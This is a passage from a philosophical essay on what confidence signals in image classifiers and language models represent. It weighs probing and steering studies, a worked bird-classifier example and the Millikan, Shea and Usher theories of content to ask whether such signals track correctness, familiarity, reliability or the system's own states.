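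### Signals that predict behavior better than truth

A signal may control behavior and still predict correctness poorly. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, asked eight models to rate their answers and later to choose whether to show each answer to a user or abstain. The ratings predicted this choice better than they predicted correctness. In Gemma 4 31B, a probe of the activations just after the answer scored a randomly chosen abstention above a randomly chosen commitment 94% of the time. A probe for correctness separated right from wrong answers only 66% of the time.

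This alone does not show that the ratings represent a readiness to commit. The bird classifier's "high" predicts the gate's acceptance perfectly, because the gate accepts every "high", but it matches correctness in only 915 of the 1,000 cases. Any signal that controls a decision through a threshold could show such a difference. Kumaran therefore removed the part of the ratings that the answer's probability could predict. In four models that answered without reasoning first, the remainder still predicted abstention but separated right answers from wrong ones no better than chance.

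Kumaran concludes that the ratings are a readout of readiness to commit. This seems right as a description of what the ratings correlate with, but it does not settle what they represent. On Millikan's theory, the part of the ratings that is unrelated to correctness could be an error in a signal of right answers, just as an overly cautious gate could hand over right answers. Whether the ratings represent correctness or readiness to commit depends on why the model came to use them. Kumaran suggests that training may have rewarded caution and a style of response without tying them closely to correctness. The ratings would then resemble a head and gate trained together on a reward that only partly depends on right answers. The study did not examine the training, so this remains a hypothesis.

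Steering in Gemma 4 also gives some evidence of use. The researcher took the direction associated with high ratings and removed the part it shared with the direction for high answer probabilities. Pushing the activations toward low ratings along the remaining direction made the model abstain more often. Pushing them the other way had a smaller effect, perhaps because the model already rarely abstained.

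In other settings, the stated number barely affects the decision. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave models a scoring rule like the gate's, but with a penalty of up to 100 points for a wrong answer. On a benchmark of very hard questions, ten models continued to answer nearly everything as the penalty rose. GPT-5-mini's average stated confidence was 67% at penalties of 10 or more, where answering is worthwhile only if confidence is above about 91%. Its choices matched the best policy for its stated confidence in only 26% of cases. Telling models to use their confidence when deciding made almost no difference.

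For this decision, the stated number therefore resembles the unconnected head. When the researchers themselves applied the best threshold to GPT-5-mini's stated confidence, its average score, scaled by the penalty, improved from −0.537 to −0.087. On Millikan's theory, a threshold rule like this can give the number a consumer that the model lacked, and the number could come to represent a right answer if engineers kept the rule for that reason. Wang and colleagues point out that an unstated internal probability may match the models' decisions better.

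This result is compatible with the effect of instructed thresholds on GPT-4o. In the GPT-4o study, the prompt gave a percentage to compare with confidence, while here the model had to work one out from the penalty. The models also differed, so we cannot tell from the two studies whether this extra step explains the different results.

### Probes that find correctness, and what follows from using them

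Several studies test whether a direction that predicts correctness also affects what a model does. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) found such a direction with 200 questions and steered along it on 617 others. The share of answers counted as correct was 9.1 percentage points higher at one extreme of steering than at the other. With a random direction, the change was −0.8 points. This is evidence that the direction plays some role in producing answers, which weakens the verdict of "nothing" for the activations behind an outside probe. But the experiment does not show that the direction works as a confidence signal, because improving an answer is different from using a signal to decide how far to rely on that answer.

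A probe that predicts correctness may not be useful for steering. *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026) tested six models that generate code by gradually removing noise. Probes could read information about correctness from all six, but steering gave no dependable improvement. *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (2026) found that probes could predict early in a model's reasoning whether its final answer would be correct, but cautions that the probe's direction may not be the best one for steering. A failed intervention is therefore weak evidence that a model does not use the information, since the researcher may have steered along the wrong direction.

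In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) found the nearly perpendicular directions for accuracy and stated confidence, mentioned in the first section, in three families of models with about 7 or 8 billion parameters each. Steering Mistral-7B along the stated-confidence direction changed its average stated confidence on a set of math problems from 23% at one extreme to 99% at the other.

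The accuracy signal was present but did not determine what the models said, so the researchers built a two-stage procedure that reads the model's internal estimate of accuracy and then steers the stated confidence to match. This reduced calibration error by a factor of 4 to 7. The procedure connects an outside probe to something that acts on its output. On the use-based theories, that output previously had content only because the researchers read it. If they keep the procedure because it makes stated confidence match accuracy, the output gains a consumer whose success depends on how often the model is right. The output then comes to represent how often the model is right, although neither the probe nor the model's weights have changed.

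## What trained signals follow when correctness, familiarity and reliability come apart

The steering experiments test whether a model uses a confidence signal. Other experiments use inputs for which correctness, familiarity and reliability differ, to test which of them the signal follows. On the correlation view, these experiments come close to measuring what the signal represents. On the other accounts, training or use fixes what the signal represents, and the experiments show how often it is wrong. They can also rule out some contents, since a signal that never varied with familiarity cannot have persisted because it indicated familiarity.

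### Inputs that separate the conditions

Ambiguous photographs are a third kind of input that separates the conditions, after the willow tit and the puffin drawing. For example, a tit in silhouette could be either a marsh tit or a willow tit. The network may extract all the information in the photograph and still name the bird correctly only half the time. Its internal state is then unreliable by the first section's definition, although nothing went wrong in the processing.

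| Input | Signal that follows correctness | Signal that follows familiarity | Signal that follows reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar, right answer (puffin drawing) | "High" | "Low" | "High" |
| Familiar, wrong answer (willow tit) | "Low" | "High" | "High" |
| Familiar but ambiguous (silhouette) | "High" only when the guess is right | "High" | "Low" |

The 1,000 photographs also allow comparisons between cases that differ in only one of the three conditions. When all three held, the signal was "high" in 98.8% of cases. The table shows the results when only one failed.

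| Condition that fails | Cases | Share "high" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 850 | 98.8% |
| Correctness | 20 | 90% |
| Familiarity | 10 | 50% |
| Reliability | 40 | 25% |

The signal follows reliability most closely and correctness least. In the earlier comparison, by contrast, "high" had more mutual information with correctness than with familiarity. Most of the correlation with correctness came from reliability, since unreliable states produce most of the wrong answers. The familiarity result rests on only ten drawings, so a developer would need to collect more before relying on it.

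The small effect of correctness is expected, because the network gives the same signal for birds that put it into the same state. Experiments can therefore show how finely a signal distinguishes states, but they cannot find a signal that follows correctness where the states are the same. They are better at separating familiarity from correctness and reliability.

### Detectors of unfamiliar images

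Engineers often use a classifier's largest class probability to detect unfamiliar images. Li and colleagues tested this use with ambiguous images from ImageNet, a standard collection of labeled photographs. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects, so more than one label could be right. Networks trained on ImageNet were less certain about these photographs than about others in the collection. Signals based on class probabilities could hardly separate them from unfamiliar images, with a ranking score of about 0.6. (A ranking score is the probability that the signal puts a randomly chosen case of one kind above a randomly chosen case of the other, so 0.5 is no better than chance.)

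Unfamiliar images also often got high confidence scores. Li and colleagues tested 14 networks with thresholds that let through 95% of the familiar images, and on average these thresholds also let through more than 60% of the unfamiliar ones. For photographs of striped textures, the signals did no better than chance.

These results show that the signals follow familiarity poorly, but only the ambiguous photographs give a reason to think they follow correctness instead. A network that has never learned a label for stripes cannot name a striped texture correctly, so high confidence is an error whether the signal represents correctness or familiarity. High confidence might be accurate if the signal represents reliability, because the texture may produce a state that usually leads to right answers. Low confidence in the label for an ambiguous photograph is appropriate if the signal represents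 whether that label is right, but it is an error if the signal represents familiarity.

Detectors that measure the distance between internal features can fail for a different reason. Li and colleagues trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The dogs' features overlapped almost entirely with the cats', and the distance measure separated dogs from familiar images with a ranking score of only 0.537. This detector measures how unusual the network's internal state is, and an unfamiliar animal can produce an ordinary state.

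The problem of the label and the feature also arises for familiarity, even when a network is trained on examples of unfamiliar images. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognize keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else". The network then put bottles and cans in the "anything else" class, but often not hamsters or mice, which are more like the classes it was trained to recognize. On the training view, the output could represent unfamiliarity, because that is what the label meant, or resemblance to cups and skyscrapers.

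Another proposal is to measure uncertainty about the network's weights, for example by training several networks and checking whether they agree. Li and colleagues object that this uncertainty shrinks as the amount of familiar training data grows, and would disappear with unlimited data, even though unfamiliar images would still exist. So this signal follows how well the training data determine the weights, which is different from whether the current image resembles those data.

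Li and colleagues conclude that all these methods answer the wrong question. This criticism assumes that the signal is supposed to indicate familiarity. Training did not give the largest class probability that function, because the loss compared it only with the class label. But if engineers keep the number as a detector because it finds unfamiliar images, then on Millikan's and Shea's theories its confident responses to striped textures misrepresent the textures as familiar. In that case, the criticism is that engineers gave the number a content that it does not follow well.

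In some cases, a confidence signal that followed familiarity would be defective. Li and colleagues distinguish images of new classes from images of familiar classes in a new form, such as cartoons instead of photographs. Engineers usually want a classifier to name a cartoon bird correctly, so they design networks whose output changes as little as possible with the form of the image. The better this works, the harder it is to tell from the class probabilities that the image is a cartoon. Training a network to be uncertain about a separate set of unfamiliar images improved the detection of most new classes, but it reduced accuracy on altered images of familiar classes by more than 10%.

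### Probes tested on new subjects

A common test for language models is to train a probe for correctness on one collection of questions and apply it to another. If the probe relies on something found only in the first collection, it should fail on the second.

Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, applied this test to six openly available models. They recorded each model's activations at the end of a question, before the model began to answer. The probe was the difference between the average activations for trivia questions the model then answered correctly and the average for those it got wrong. It also predicted success on questions about which country a city is in, when a notable person was born and which country won an Olympic medal.

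On trivia, the best classifier that read only the wording of the question did slightly better than the probe. On the other subjects, the probe's ranking score was higher than that of the best alternative, by 10 to 22 points for birth years and 5 to 18 points for cities. So the probe seems to follow something about what the model knows that one can't infer from the question's topic.

The probe did well on simple sums, but its predictions were close to chance on GSM8K, a dataset of arithmetic word problems for schoolchildren. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues suggest that a model may represent factual and arithmetical correctness separately. Alternatively, the probe may partly follow familiarity. A model that has often read about a city probably knows its country, so familiarity would predict success on such questions. But familiarity with the names in a word problem would help little in predicting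 whether the model will make a mistake in the calculation. The datasets on cities and people each contain only one kind of question, so they cannot show whether the probe follows familiarity with the name or knowledge of the answer.

*The Confidence Manifold* controls for familiarity better, because it pairs a right and a wrong answer to the same question. Its main dataset, TruthfulQA, contains questions that tempt people to repeat common misconceptions, such as that Sydney is the capital of Australia, so a false answer can be very familiar. Probes across 11 models had ranking scores between 0.80 and 0.97, far better than measures of uncertainty based on the models' outputs. On ordinary questions, the probes only matched those measures. This suggests that the outputs follow correctness mostly where the familiar answer is also the right one. However, the probes read the models' activations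 on answers the researchers supplied, so the result may not carry over to answers the models produce themselves.

Probes trained on one collection had ranking scores of only 0.39 to 0.66 on the others. Training on several collections together raised this to between 0.73 and 0.91 for instruction-tuned models with at least a billion weights. How well a probe transfers also depends on the model. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), a probe for a Llama model beat a baseline that always predicts the more common outcome by 18.9 percentage points on the collection it was trained on and by 15.2 on other collections. Probes for a Gemma and a Qwen model did worse than this baseline, on average, on other collections.

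A probe that fails to transfer may still represent correctness, just as a kitchen thermometer still represents temperature when it gives wrong readings in a furnace. On the training view, a probe trained on right/wrong labels could represent correctness and still be wrong about most word problems. Failure to transfer is stronger evidence against the view that a probe represents whatever it correlates with best across all collections, since there may be no single condition that it follows in all of them.

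Labels can also separate cases by something other than what their names suggest. *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) reports that the standard way of computing a correctness direction finds activations that mark a text as an answer, whether right or wrong. A version that contrasts right answers with wrong ones had a ranking score of 0.693. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) labels a question "unknown" if none of a model's six answers was correct. Abstentions, where the model declined to answer, made up 82% of the "unknown" cases for a Llama model, 92% for a Qwen model and 68% for a Gemma model. The resulting direction therefore mainly separates questions the model will decline from questions it will answer correctly. It could track the model's caution and reveal little about its mistakes when it does answer.

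### A familiar name and an unknown fact

A test that separates familiarity from knowledge needs a familiar name and a fact about that person that the model hasn't learned. In 2025, researchers found such a case in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from Anthropic. They traced what determines whether the model answers by using features, patterns of internal activity that researchers can identify and label.

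Some features that lead the model to say it cannot answer seem to be active by default whenever a user asks a question. When the model was asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, features that the researchers labeled as marking known names and known answers suppressed these default features, and the model answered "basketball". When it was asked about Michael Batkin, an unknown name, the default features stayed active and the model declined to answer. When the researchers strengthened the known-answer features during the Batkin question, the model named a sport, apparently at random.

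The model also made this mistake without any intervention. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, it named a well-known paper on image recognition that he did not write. Some of the known-name and known-answer features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan. When the researchers suppressed them strongly enough, the model declined to answer. Karpathy's name was probably familiar enough to suppress the default refusal, even though the model had not learned what he had written. The interventions were much stronger than the features' normal activity, so the features are probably only part of the mechanism.

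If a single feature does the suppressing and it represents that the name is familiar, it was accurate for Karpathy and the mistake came later. If it instead represents that the model knows the answer, the feature itself was wrong.

On the correlation view, what the feature represents depends on how it responds to other names. Suppose a researcher asks 100 questions. The name is familiar in 70 of them, and the model knows the answer to 50 of those 70. The feature is active for all 50 known answers, for 16 of the 20 familiar names where the model does not know the answer, and for none of the 30 unfamiliar names. The probability that it is active is 1.00 given a known answer, but 66/70, or 0.94, given a familiar name. By Usher's conditions, it therefore represents a known answer and was wrong 16 times. If it had been active for all 20 familiar names without a known answer, the two probabilities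 would be equal, and under Usher's theory it would represent neither a known answer nor a familiar name.

On the training view, what the feature represents depends on which examples shaped its connection to the default. Text prediction trains a model to continue with something plausible even when it does not know a fact, and developers later train it not to invent answers. If this later training contrasted famous people only with unknown ones, familiarity and knowledge would have occurred together, and the loss would not distinguish between them. If it also penalized invented facts about famous people, the model's knowledge of the answers would explain better than familiarity why the connection persisted. The feature's activation for Karpathy would then be an error that training had failed to remove.

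On Millikan's theory, the feature's consumer is the part of the network that declines to answer unless something suppresses it. Suppose this part persisted because it let the model give right answers and held back invented ones. When suppressing it helped, it did so because the model knew the answer. A familiar name made this likely but did not help when the fact was unknown. So the feature represents that the model knows the answer, and it misrepresented the Karpathy question, where only the name was familiar. But the feature might have another consumer. If a different part of the network used it to decide whether to explain who a person is, a familiar name would be enough for success, and the same activity would be accurate for that part.

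Shea's theory gives the same result for a single feature that controls whether the model answers. But the researchers found separate features for names and for answers, which resemble the stages of the two-stage bird classifier. If the first set recognizes names and the second combines this with information about the question, the name features could correctly represent Karpathy as familiar while the answer features were wrong. This explanation is attractive because it places the mistake in the step from the name to the answer. It requires evidence that the two sets do different things, since otherwise the separate labels might reflect only how the researchers grouped the features. On Egan's view, either label could be a useful gloss.

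A better experiment would test the model on several questions about the same person, some easy and some obscure. If the feature's activity stayed the same while the model's knowledge varied, the feature would be tracking the name. This would not by itself refute Millikan's verdict, since a signal can represent a known answer and still track it unreliably. But it would show that the model had no internal signal at that point to separate what it knows about Karpathy from what it merely associates with him.

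People's confidence has a similar weakness. Fleming describes research on people trying to recall something difficult. The more related information they can bring to mind, the more confident they are that they would recognize the answer, even though that information may be irrelevant to whether they would.

### Weak evidence and high noise

Even a signal that perfectly tracks the chance of a right answer can fail to show why that chance is low. In *Confidence at the limits of human nested cognition*, Recht, Jovanovic and colleagues (2022) cite a finding by Zylberberg and Yang that perceptual confidence does not distinguish a lack of evidence from high sensory noise. Confidence is low in both cases, but looking for more information is valuable only in the first.

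Suppose the network tells marsh tits from willow tits using a single measurement, which is usually positive for marsh tits and negative for willow tits. For a particular marsh tit, the measurement has an average of *m* and a random error with standard deviation *s*. If the error is normally distributed, the network names the bird correctly with probability Φ(*m*/*s*), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

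One photograph is clear but shows only part of the bird, so *m* is 0.5 and *s* is 1. Another shows the whole bird but is very grainy, so *m* is 1.5 and *s* is 3. In both cases *m*/*s* is 0.5 and the network is right 69% of the time, so a perfectly calibrated signal would be 0.69 for both. If the routine that reruns the network can use a wider crop of the clear photograph, *m* rises to 1.5 and the chance of a right answer rises to 93%. A different crop of the grainy photograph has the same grain, so the chance stays at 69%.

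This makes no difference to the gate, because 0.69 is below the 83% threshold and both photographs should go to a person. But the routine needs information about whether running the network again would help. On Millikan's and Shea's theories, 0.69 could be accurate for the gate and still be inaccurate for the routine in the case of the grainy photograph. The estimate of correctness is already perfect, so the routine needs a second signal to avoid this error.

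The two photographs can also distinguish a signal of correctness from a signal of evidence strength. *Modality independent or modality specific?* describes models of human confidence in which people are more confident when a measurement is further from the boundary between the categories. Only some of these models assume that people also allow for noise. Suppose the bird classifier outputs "high" whenever its measurement is more than 1.5 from zero, whatever the noise. It would give "high" to 18% of measurements from the clear photograph and 66% from the grainy one, although the network is equally accurate on both.

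An experiment that varied only how far a bird's features were from the boundary would miss this problem. *Comparing Bayesian and non-Bayesian accounts of human confidence reports* argues that an experimenter has to vary a stimulus's reliability as well as its value to test whether people take their own uncertainty into account. For a classifier, this means adding grain or fog to photographs and checking whether the signal falls as much as accuracy does.

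Some psychologists have argued that people are overconfident about certain stimuli because they ignore the noise in their own thinking. *Human-like dissociations between confidence and accuracy in convolutional neural networks* argues instead that people are overconfident because these stimuli increase both the distance between the categories and the variability of the evidence. Simulations based on this idea also reproduced a finding that people adjust too little when one category is more common. If this explanation is right, overconfidence does not show that people ignore noise.

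Recht and colleagues argue that choosing between looking again and giving up requires a further signal about the quality of one's confidence. In their experiment, 12 experienced observers, including three of the researchers, judged which of two striped patterns had wider stripes and rated their confidence. The observers then chose which of two ratings better reflected their accuracy, and did so better than chance. This suggests that people have some information about their confidence beyond the rating itself. But the patterns were equally difficult throughout, so the experiment did not test whether people can use this information to tell weak evidence from noise.

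A system can also form separate estimates of what is in a scene and how reliable the reports about it are. *Learning a metacognition for object perception* (Berke, Belledonne and Jara-Ettinger, 2020) describes a model called MetaGen, which receives only the lists of objects that a visual system reports from several views of a scene. It assumes that the objects stay the same between views. If a cylinder appears in two of three reports, MetaGen can infer that the cylinder was there and that the visual system sometimes misses cylinders. It estimates both what is in the scene and how often the visual system misses each kind of object or reports one that isn't there, without being given the right answers.

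Berke and colleagues tested MetaGen on 35,000 simulated visual systems. Its final estimates of which objects were present were right 85.6% of the time, compared with 80.3% for a rule that accepts any object reported in more than half of the views. The advantage was greatest for fairly noisy systems, where MetaGen was right 58.9% of the time and the rule 19.2%. Unlike the rule, which treats every report alike, MetaGen can discount an object reported in most views if the system often falsely reports objects of that kind.

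## Is the signal about the answer or about the system's own state?

MetaGen keeps its estimate of what is in a scene separate from its estimate of how often the visual system makes mistakes, so it is clear which of the two is about the world. A single confidence number has no such division. When the bird classifier answers "wren" and outputs "high", the signal could represent any of three things:

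- This bird is a wren.
- The answer "wren" is right.
- The internal state behind this answer is reliable.

"This bird is a wren" is about the bird, while "the answer is right" is about one of the system's own representations. A signal with the second content would therefore be a metarepresentation, a representation about another representation. A signal about reliability would be about the network's internal state, since reliability is a property of that state.

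A signal can represent something inside the system without being a metarepresentation. For example, a sensor that measures the computer chip's temperature represents part of the system, but not a representation. Sebastián and Artiga note that on some views, including Shea's, a metarepresentation must also represent the other state as a representation. Representing a state as reliable probably meets this requirement, because a state is reliable if states of its kind usually lead to correct names.

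If the network answers "wren" and the gate receives that answer unchanged, the answer is right exactly when the bird is a wren. The two conditions are no longer equivalent if a filter that uses the photograph's location changes the answer before it reaches the gate. In every row of the table, the network itself answered "marsh tit".

| Case | "The bird is a marsh tit" | "The answer is right" | "The state is reliable" |
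|---|---|---|---|
| Willow tit, no filter | False | False | True |
| Willow tit, and the filter corrects the answer to "willow tit" | False | True | True |
| Marsh tit, and the filter wrongly changes the answer to "willow tit" | True | False | True |
| Marsh tit in silhouette, where the network guessed, no filter | True | True | False |

### Why correlation cannot separate the two levels

Sebastián and Artiga argue that theories based only on correlation cannot distinguish representing a state from representing what that state represents. Their main target is Usher's theory, on which a state represents whatever makes it most probable, provided no other state makes that thing more probable.

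Their first example is a person who sees a moving red ball. The brain registers color and motion in separate states and then combines them in a later state, which we would say represents the ball. But the ball affects the later state only through the earlier ones, so the earlier states predict the later one at least as well as the ball does. The theory therefore implies that the later state represents activity in the person's own visual system.

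An earlier version of Sebastián and Artiga's argument in *Information and Metacognition* used only the motion state. The philosopher Dan Ryder pointed out that this fails if many moving things are not red. If 20 of 100 moving objects are red, the motion state leads to the combined state only about 20% of the time, whereas a moving red object nearly always does. Ryder suggested considering the color and motion states together, and Sebastián and Artiga adopted this change.

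Rosa Cao, another commentator, objected that perception is more stable than its early stages. A red ball looks red in sunlight and in shade, although the early states differ, so the later state could correlate better with the ball than with any one early state. Sebastián and Artiga reply that the later state still correlates best with the occurrence of one or another of the early states.

The objection seems to fail against Usher's first condition even without this reply. Suppose a network has three activation patterns, one each for wrens seen from the side, from behind and in flight. Each pattern always leads to the answer "wren", but the network gives that answer for only 45 of 50 wrens. Each pattern alone then makes the answer more probable than the presence of a wren does. Stability matters only for measures that also depend on how often the answer occurs without the pattern.

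The argument can also show that a signal meant to be about an internal state represents the world. Suppose 50 of the photographs show wrens, and the network's "wren" state occurs for 45 of them and for 5 other birds. A developer adds a second signal to indicate that the "wren" state is active. It comes on only when that state is strong, which happens for 36 of the 45 wrens and for 1 of the 5 other birds.

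The probability of a wren is 0.90 given the "wren" state but 0.97 given the second signal, so the second signal is the better indicator of wrens. Sebastián and Artiga likewise conclude that a higher-order state is the better indicator when it requires stronger evidence than the state it is about. Their figures give the probability of each state given something red, whereas this condition compares the probability of the thing given each state, but counts like those in the wren example support their conclusion.

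Usher's condition on what makes the signal probable usually prevents the mistake. The second signal is on in 37 of the 50 cases where the "wren" state occurs (0.74) and for 36 of the 50 wrens (0.72). But suppose it also responds to brambles, and so comes on for the 5 wrens the network missed, which were tiny birds in bramble bushes. The probability of the signal would then be 0.82 given a wren and still 0.74 given the "wren" state. By Usher's conditions, the signal would then represent a wren rather than the network's state.

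Cao replies that this begs the question, because if something in the world predicts a signal best, it is unclear why we should have called the signal a metarepresentation. Sebastián and Artiga answer that the two readings explain very different behavior, so the choice between them matters for a theory. For example, when the brambles turned the signal on for a wren that the network had missed, the signal was accurate if it represents a wren and wrong if it represents the "wren" state. A developer would need to know which it represents to repair the network.

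Cao also points out that some theories let a signal have both contents. On Brian Skyrms's theory, which resembles Isaac's, a signal's content is a list of how much it changes the probability of every state of affairs, including internal ones. But a representation and a representation of that representation could then have very similar lists, and Sebastián and Artiga object that nothing would distinguish the two representations.

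A signal's function seems the natural way to settle what the signal is about. Cao suggests that a state is about the world when the system has to deal with the world, and about another internal state when the system has to revise or control that state. Sebastián and Artiga find this promising, but point out that one can still ask why a signal's function is to indicate something external rather than internal.

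In the bird classifier, the signal's function seems specific enough to settle whether the signal is about the answer or the system's own state. The signal helps the gate when the answer is right, and it helps the routine that reruns the network when that routine replaces an unreliable state. Only the second use is about the network's internal processing.

### Shea on reward prediction errors

Some learning systems contain a signal whose only use is to correct another representation. Shea (2012), in *Reward Prediction Error Signals are Meta-Representational*, argues that such signals are about the representations they correct. If Shea is right, a form of metarepresentation occurs in simple learning from rewards, even though many people regard metarepresentation as an advanced ability. Shea considers the evidence for it in dolphins and some primates strong, but researchers disagree about other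 animals.

In the model that Shea discusses, an agent stores an estimate *V* of the reward that each option gives, and chooses options with higher estimates more often. After each choice it receives a reward *r* and computes a prediction error *δ*, which it uses to revise the estimate for the option it chose:

*δ* = *r* − *V*

new *V* = *V* + *αδ*

Here *α* is a learning rate between 0 and 1. If the estimate is 4, the reward is 10 and *α* is 0.5, the error *δ* is 6 and the new estimate is 7. Neuroscientists have found signals in the brain that behave like *δ*.

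One can reconstruct the argument as follows:

1. The error is a signal of its own, separate from the estimate.
2. The system uses the error to revise the estimate, and better estimates lead to better choices.
3. The revisions improve the estimate because the error correlates with how far the estimate was from the reward.
4. No correlation between the error and a condition in the outside world explains this as directly.
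5. The error therefore represents that the estimate was too low or too high by a certain amount, which concerns the content of another representation.

The error also has directive content, which is to revise the estimate accordingly.

The error cannot represent the size of the reward, because a reward of 10 with an estimate of 4 gives the same error as a reward of 7 with an estimate of 1, and the system adds the same amount to the estimate in both cases. A better alternative is that the error represents how much the reward exceeded what this option usually gives. That would be a fact about the world, like how much warmer a day is than average.

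According to Cao, Shea decides between such readings by asking what would happen if the correlations were different. Suppose an option gives a reward of 10 half the time and 4 half the time, averaging 7, but the agent's estimate is 4. If the error measured how far each reward was from the true average, it would be 3 or −3, so on average the estimate would stay at 4. If the error measures how far each reward is from the estimate, it is 6 or 0, which raises the estimate by 1.5 on average after one choice. So the learning works only because the error tracks the mistake in the estimate.

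Subtracting one internal quantity from another does not by itself make a signal metarepresentational. Shea's machine that travels to a charging point does this too, but the difference it computes represents the distance to the charger. The machine uses that difference to move, whereas the learner uses its own to change an estimate.

### Feelings, traffic lights and weak beliefs

Shea also considers possible ways to deflate the metarepresentational reading, and discusses Joëlle Proust and Peter Carruthers on metacognitive feelings, such as the sense that one knows a name one cannot yet recall.

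Proust (2019) holds that people and some animals have "procedural" metacognition, meaning that they reliably monitor their own thinking without representing their mental states as mental states. Proust's *The Representational Structure of Feelings* describes feelings as nonconceptual, with the function of evaluating and guiding action. Proust has compared them to traffic lights, which stop or redirect cars without reporting anything. On this reading, *δ* raises or lowers the estimate but does not refer to it.

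This comparison leaves out why the control works. A traffic light on a fixed timer needs no information about the cars, but one with sensors in the road works better than a timer only if its changes match the traffic. The learner's error signal is more like the light with sensors, since random signals would push the estimate away from the truth as often as toward it. The disagreement with Proust may therefore be mostly about what it takes to represent a mental state "as" a mental state. Shea agrees that procedural metacognition does not require a person to conceptualize the process, but holds that it is still about the process. If representing does not require concepts, Proust's evidence about young children and animals is compatible with Shea's conclusion.

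Carruthers offers a first-order account, which explains the behavior of animals and young children by states about the world. For example, a monkey in an experiment may decline a hard test because it only weakly expects either button to bring food and dislikes the delay after a mistake. That expectation is about the buttons, not about another expectation. This explanation is attractive where the strength of a state is enough to explain the behavior, but *δ* is a separate signal that changes the estimate, not the estimate's strength. An estimate of 4 is the same whether the next reward turns out to be 4 or 10, but *δ* is different.

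Millikan's theory can lead to a similar result. Some neuroscientists and philosophers propose that the brain is a hierarchy of models, each predicting the activity of the level below. When a prediction fails, the lower level sends back an error signal. For example, someone who wakes in the dark may see a threatening figure in the corner, then turn on the light and see clothes on a chair. The prediction of a human shape now fails, and the error leads the brain to a better hypothesis.

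On Millikan's approach, the lower level produces the error signal and the higher level, whose function is to improve its predictions, consumes it. Revising a model in response to the signal helps when the earlier prediction differed from the input by the amount signaled. The signal's descriptive content is therefore this difference, and its directive content is to revise the model or act so that the prediction comes true. The error concerns the prediction rather than the model behind it, because a good model sometimes makes a prediction that fails. This conclusion depends on the brain having such a hierarchy, which is not settled.

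### Representation or evaluation

In *Shannon + Friston = Content*, Figdor accepts that prediction errors have content but denies that they are representations. Figdor calls them evaluations, which a system uses to adjust itself and which have their own function and standards. If this is right, a complete theory of mental content must explain two kinds of content, and Shea is wrong to classify prediction errors as representations.

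Figdor starts from Skyrms's view that a signal's content consists of changes in probability. For example, if a signal raises one state's probability from 0.5 to 0.9 and lowers another's from 0.5 to 0.1, its content is the pair of changes, 0.85 and −2.32 bits. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith objects that a receiver wants to know what the world is probably like now, not how much the probabilities have changed. Figdor replies that this objection doesn't account for systems that communicate efficiently by sending only the difference between what they predicted and what occurred.

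The two positions fit different components of the bird classifier. "High" raises the log probability of a right answer by 0.086 bits. That moves a probability of 0.905 to 0.961, where the gate should accept, but moves a probability of 0.5 only to 0.531, where it should not. So the gate depends on the resulting probability, whereas a component that revises an estimate depends on the change. Figdor's account therefore fits prediction errors better than it fits a confidence signal at a gate.

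Even for prediction errors, the contrast with representation may be less sharp than it seems. Suppose noise makes the error 6 when the estimate was off by only 3, and *α* is 1. The new estimate is then wrong by 3 in the other direction. If this is a failure by the standards that apply to evaluations, those standards include matching the actual difference, which looks like a condition of accuracy. Figdor could say that this is a failure of control, as when a thermostat overheats a room. But we would still mention the mismatch when explaining why the estimate went wrong.

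### From prediction errors to confidence

It is tempting to conclude that a confidence signal is metarepresentational because it resembles a prediction error. But the signal of a trained head corresponds to the estimate *V* instead. Training the head's output *c* on the right/wrong label *y* with squared error in effect applies the learner's rule:

new *c* = *c* + *α*(*y* − *c*)

With *α* = 0.1 and an output of 0.9, each right answer raises the output by 0.01 and each wrong one lowers it by 0.09. Over the 18 marsh tits and 2 willow tits that put the network into the same state, these changes cancel out, as expected from the earlier result for squared error.

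The counterpart of the prediction error is *y* − *c*, the correctness label minus the head's output, and it exists only during training. Shea's argument implies at most that this error is about the head's output. It does not imply that the output is about the network's answer, since the learner's estimate in Shea's argument is an ordinary representation of reward. A skeptic could say that *c* similarly estimates a payoff, which happens to be 1 when the answer is right.

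Whether an estimate is metarepresentational depends on what it estimates. An editor's estimate of how many errors remain in a manuscript is metarepresentational because it is about sentences, which are themselves representations, whereas a fishing crew's estimate of its catch is about fish. To find out whether the classifier's signal is like the editor's estimate, we have to repeat Shea's argument with the signal in place of *δ* and the network's answer or state in place of *V*. The table does this for "low".

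| Step in the argument | Prediction error | "Low" at the gate | "Low" at the rerun routine |
|---|---|---|---|
| There is a separate signal | Yes | Yes for a trained head, doubtful for the largest class probability | Same as at the gate |
| Something uses it to correct or withhold a representation | Revises the estimate | Withholds the answer | Replaces the internal state |
| The use succeeds if | The estimate was wrong by that amount | The answer is wrong | The state is unreliable |
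| No condition in the outside world explains this as directly | Yes | Yes, if the classifier has many possible answers | Yes |
| The signal is then about | The estimate | The answer | The internal state |

The step that requires a separate signal is weakest for the largest class probability. The same number makes the network answer "marsh tit" and serves as its confidence, so a defender of Carruthers's approach can call it the strength of a classification. This fits the training view, on which the borrowed probability was about the bird. But engineers who send the number to a gate give it a second use, like that of a separate head. On Millikan's theory, the gate matters because it is a new consumer of the number, so the theory avoids the odd result that copying a number to another place in memory is enough for metarepresentation.

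The correction is also less specific. A prediction error has a size and a direction, so the learner can work out a better estimate from it, but a "low" does not indicate which species would have been right. This limits how the system can use the signal, but it doesn't stop the signal from being about the answer, just as "there is a mistake on this page" is about the page even if it does not identify the mistake.

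Taking the signal to be about whether the answer is right also assumes that the answer has content. If the species names get their content only from people, then "high" is about a representation whose content is derived.

### A signal that is the same for every answer

The gate accepts an answer when the signal is "high", whether the answer is "wren", "robin" or "marsh tit", so it is hard to read the signal as being about the bird. On that reading, "high" would mean "this bird is a wren" for one photograph and "this bird is a robin" for another, even though its effect on the gate is the same.

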